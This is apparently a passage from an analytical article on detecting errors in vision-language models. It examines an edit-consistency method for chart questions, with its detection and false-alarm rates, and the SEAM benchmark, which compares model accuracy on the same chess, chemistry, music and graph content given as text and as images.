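The zero for agreement across styles follows from the definition of a confident error. The zero in the last row, which the researchers present as independent confirmation of the blind spot, covers only ten errors. A method that detects 20% of errors would miss all ten about one time in nine. The method in the last row also reuses some of the restyled images, so selecting confident errors biases the result against it too.

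The edits supplement agreement as a general measure of confidence but don't replace it. Given one correct and one wrong answer, agreement across styles ranked the correct one higher 78.8% of the time, and the lower of the agreement score and ECS did so 90.6% of the time. Many errors vary with style, so each method catches some that the other misses. But 28 of the 97 confident errors passed every edit, so a high score on both doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

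The false-alarm rate is uncertain. In the main comparison, Khanbayov and Kurban report that ECS wrongly rejects 14% of correct answers at the usual threshold of 0.5, but for two of the three runs they report 4.0% at the same threshold. Both figures can be right only if the rate in the remaining run was about 34%. They used that run to choose a new threshold of 0.70, at which ECS rejects an answer that fails even one of three edits. On the other two runs, the new threshold raised the share of confident errors detected from 50% to 69%, and the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 13.8%.

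False alarms occur because a mismatch shows only that at least one of the two answers is wrong. If the model reads the original chart correctly but misreads the edited one, the mismatch still counts against the original answer.

### When the misreading changes

The theory assumes that the model misreads both charts by the same rule. A real model may read a short bar correctly and a tall one badly, or misread a value only when another bar is nearby. Such errors don't have to follow the theory's algebra, but they will often produce a mismatch. This helps detection, but it also means that a high detection rate doesn't confirm the theory.

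Two of the edits also made the charts easier. Deleting the largest category raised accuracy by 6.9 to 12.5 points, and the addition raised it by 3.8 to 8.4. A model that misreads the original but reads the easier chart correctly will usually fail the test. Its first answer is a real error, but the test detects it because the second chart is easier, not because the misreading and the edit fail to commute. The other three edits changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points. Easier charts are unlikely to explain the main pattern, since the multiplication detected the most errors with almost no change in difficulty, while deleting the largest category detected few even though it made the charts much easier.

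Most charts in reports and articles come without their data, so a tester has to recover the table first. Khanbayov and Kurban tried this with 300 questions from ChartQA, of which 230 had numerical answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted tables for 218 of these. The researchers redrew each table as a chart, doubled every value and tested two models from other developers. The second answer was not twice the first in 47.5% of cases for GPT-4o and 22.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

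Not all of these mismatches are errors, because doubling the data doesn't double every numerical answer. If a question asks how many countries have the same value, the answer doesn't change. The researchers found that such counts made up only 1.4% of the cases. But years and ratios between two values also stay the same, so a tester should check for those too.

### The same content as text and as an image: SEAM

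A tester can also give a model the same content as text and as a picture. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) does this in four fields that have both a standard text notation and a standard kind of picture, using software to convert one into the other. The benchmark has 16 tasks, each with 200 four-option multiple-choice questions.

| Field | Text | Image | GPT-5: text / image | Claude Opus 4.1: text / image |
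|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Position in FEN notation | Board | 71.0% / 74.6% | 80.6% / 71.8% |
| Chemistry | Molecule in SMILES notation | Structural diagram | 91.0% / 75.8% | 94.5% / 85.1% |
| Music | Tune in ABC notation | Sheet music | 80.6% / 34.3% | 58.1% / 34.8% |
| Graphs | Table of connections | Points joined by lines | 79.1% / 68.4% | 97.4% / 39.4% |

*SEAM's four fields and the accuracy of two models, from Tang and colleagues.*

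SEAM is an invariance test, but it can detect some errors that restyling can't. Restyling misses an error when a model misreads every version in the same way. SEAM also presents the problem as text, and a model that misreads lines in a drawing can't make that mistake with a table of connections. For example, Gemma-3-12B correctly found two paths between two points from the table but counted four in the picture, because it saw lines that weren't there. Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly counted 11 carbon atoms in a diagram but only 7 in the text, which its tokenizer had split into misleading pieces. SEAM can still miss errors in reasoning, because a model that doesn't understand chess may choose the same bad move from the text and the board.

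Tang and colleagues tested 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and measured how often each gave the same answer to both forms:

| Model | Accuracy: text | Accuracy: image | Agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7% | 65.3% | 63.0% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 63.2% | 62.7% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.7% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 48.2% | 50.3% | 36.9% |
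| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7% | 47.5% | 44.7% | 33.9% |

*Results for five models, from Tang and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.*

Accurate models agree with themselves more often simply because both answers are more often correct. The last column shows how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. For accuracies p and r, this is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)/3. The measured agreement is only 7 to 13 points higher, so a model's success with one form only weakly predicts its success with the other on the same question.

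Part of the disagreement could come from the conversion. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a chess position in text contains details that a picture of the board doesn't always reveal. A player may castle, moving the king and a rook together, only if neither piece has moved before. A pawn may capture another *en passant* only immediately after that pawn has advanced two squares. The text records whether these moves are available, but the picture shows only where the pieces are now. The missing details can matter for questions about which move is legal, but not for questions about which piece attacks two others at once. Tang and colleagues say this affects very few cases.

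The text also states whose turn it is. The images indicate this by showing the board upside down when Black is to move. Unless the question also includes this information, a model must know the convention to tell whose turn it is.

A more serious doubt is that the sheet music may be too small to read. The note-counting and bar-counting tasks use tunes of 24 to 48 bars, each fitted into an image of 600 by 600 pixels. If a tune takes up ten lines, each line has 60 pixels of height, including the space around it. One music task asks which bar contains a dotted note, and at that size the dot might be only a pixel or two wide. No model scored above 41% on the music images, where guessing would score 25%, but this could be because of the image size rather than because the models are bad at reading music.

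Tang and colleagues tested whether their results were robust to changes in the images, but they did not test this for music. They changed the resolution of chess boards, converted boards to black and white, and rotated molecules by 180 degrees. The accuracy of the Qwen2.5-VL models changed by at most 3.1 points. To find out whether the sheet music is equivalent to its text, a tester would have to ask musicians to answer the questions from the images.
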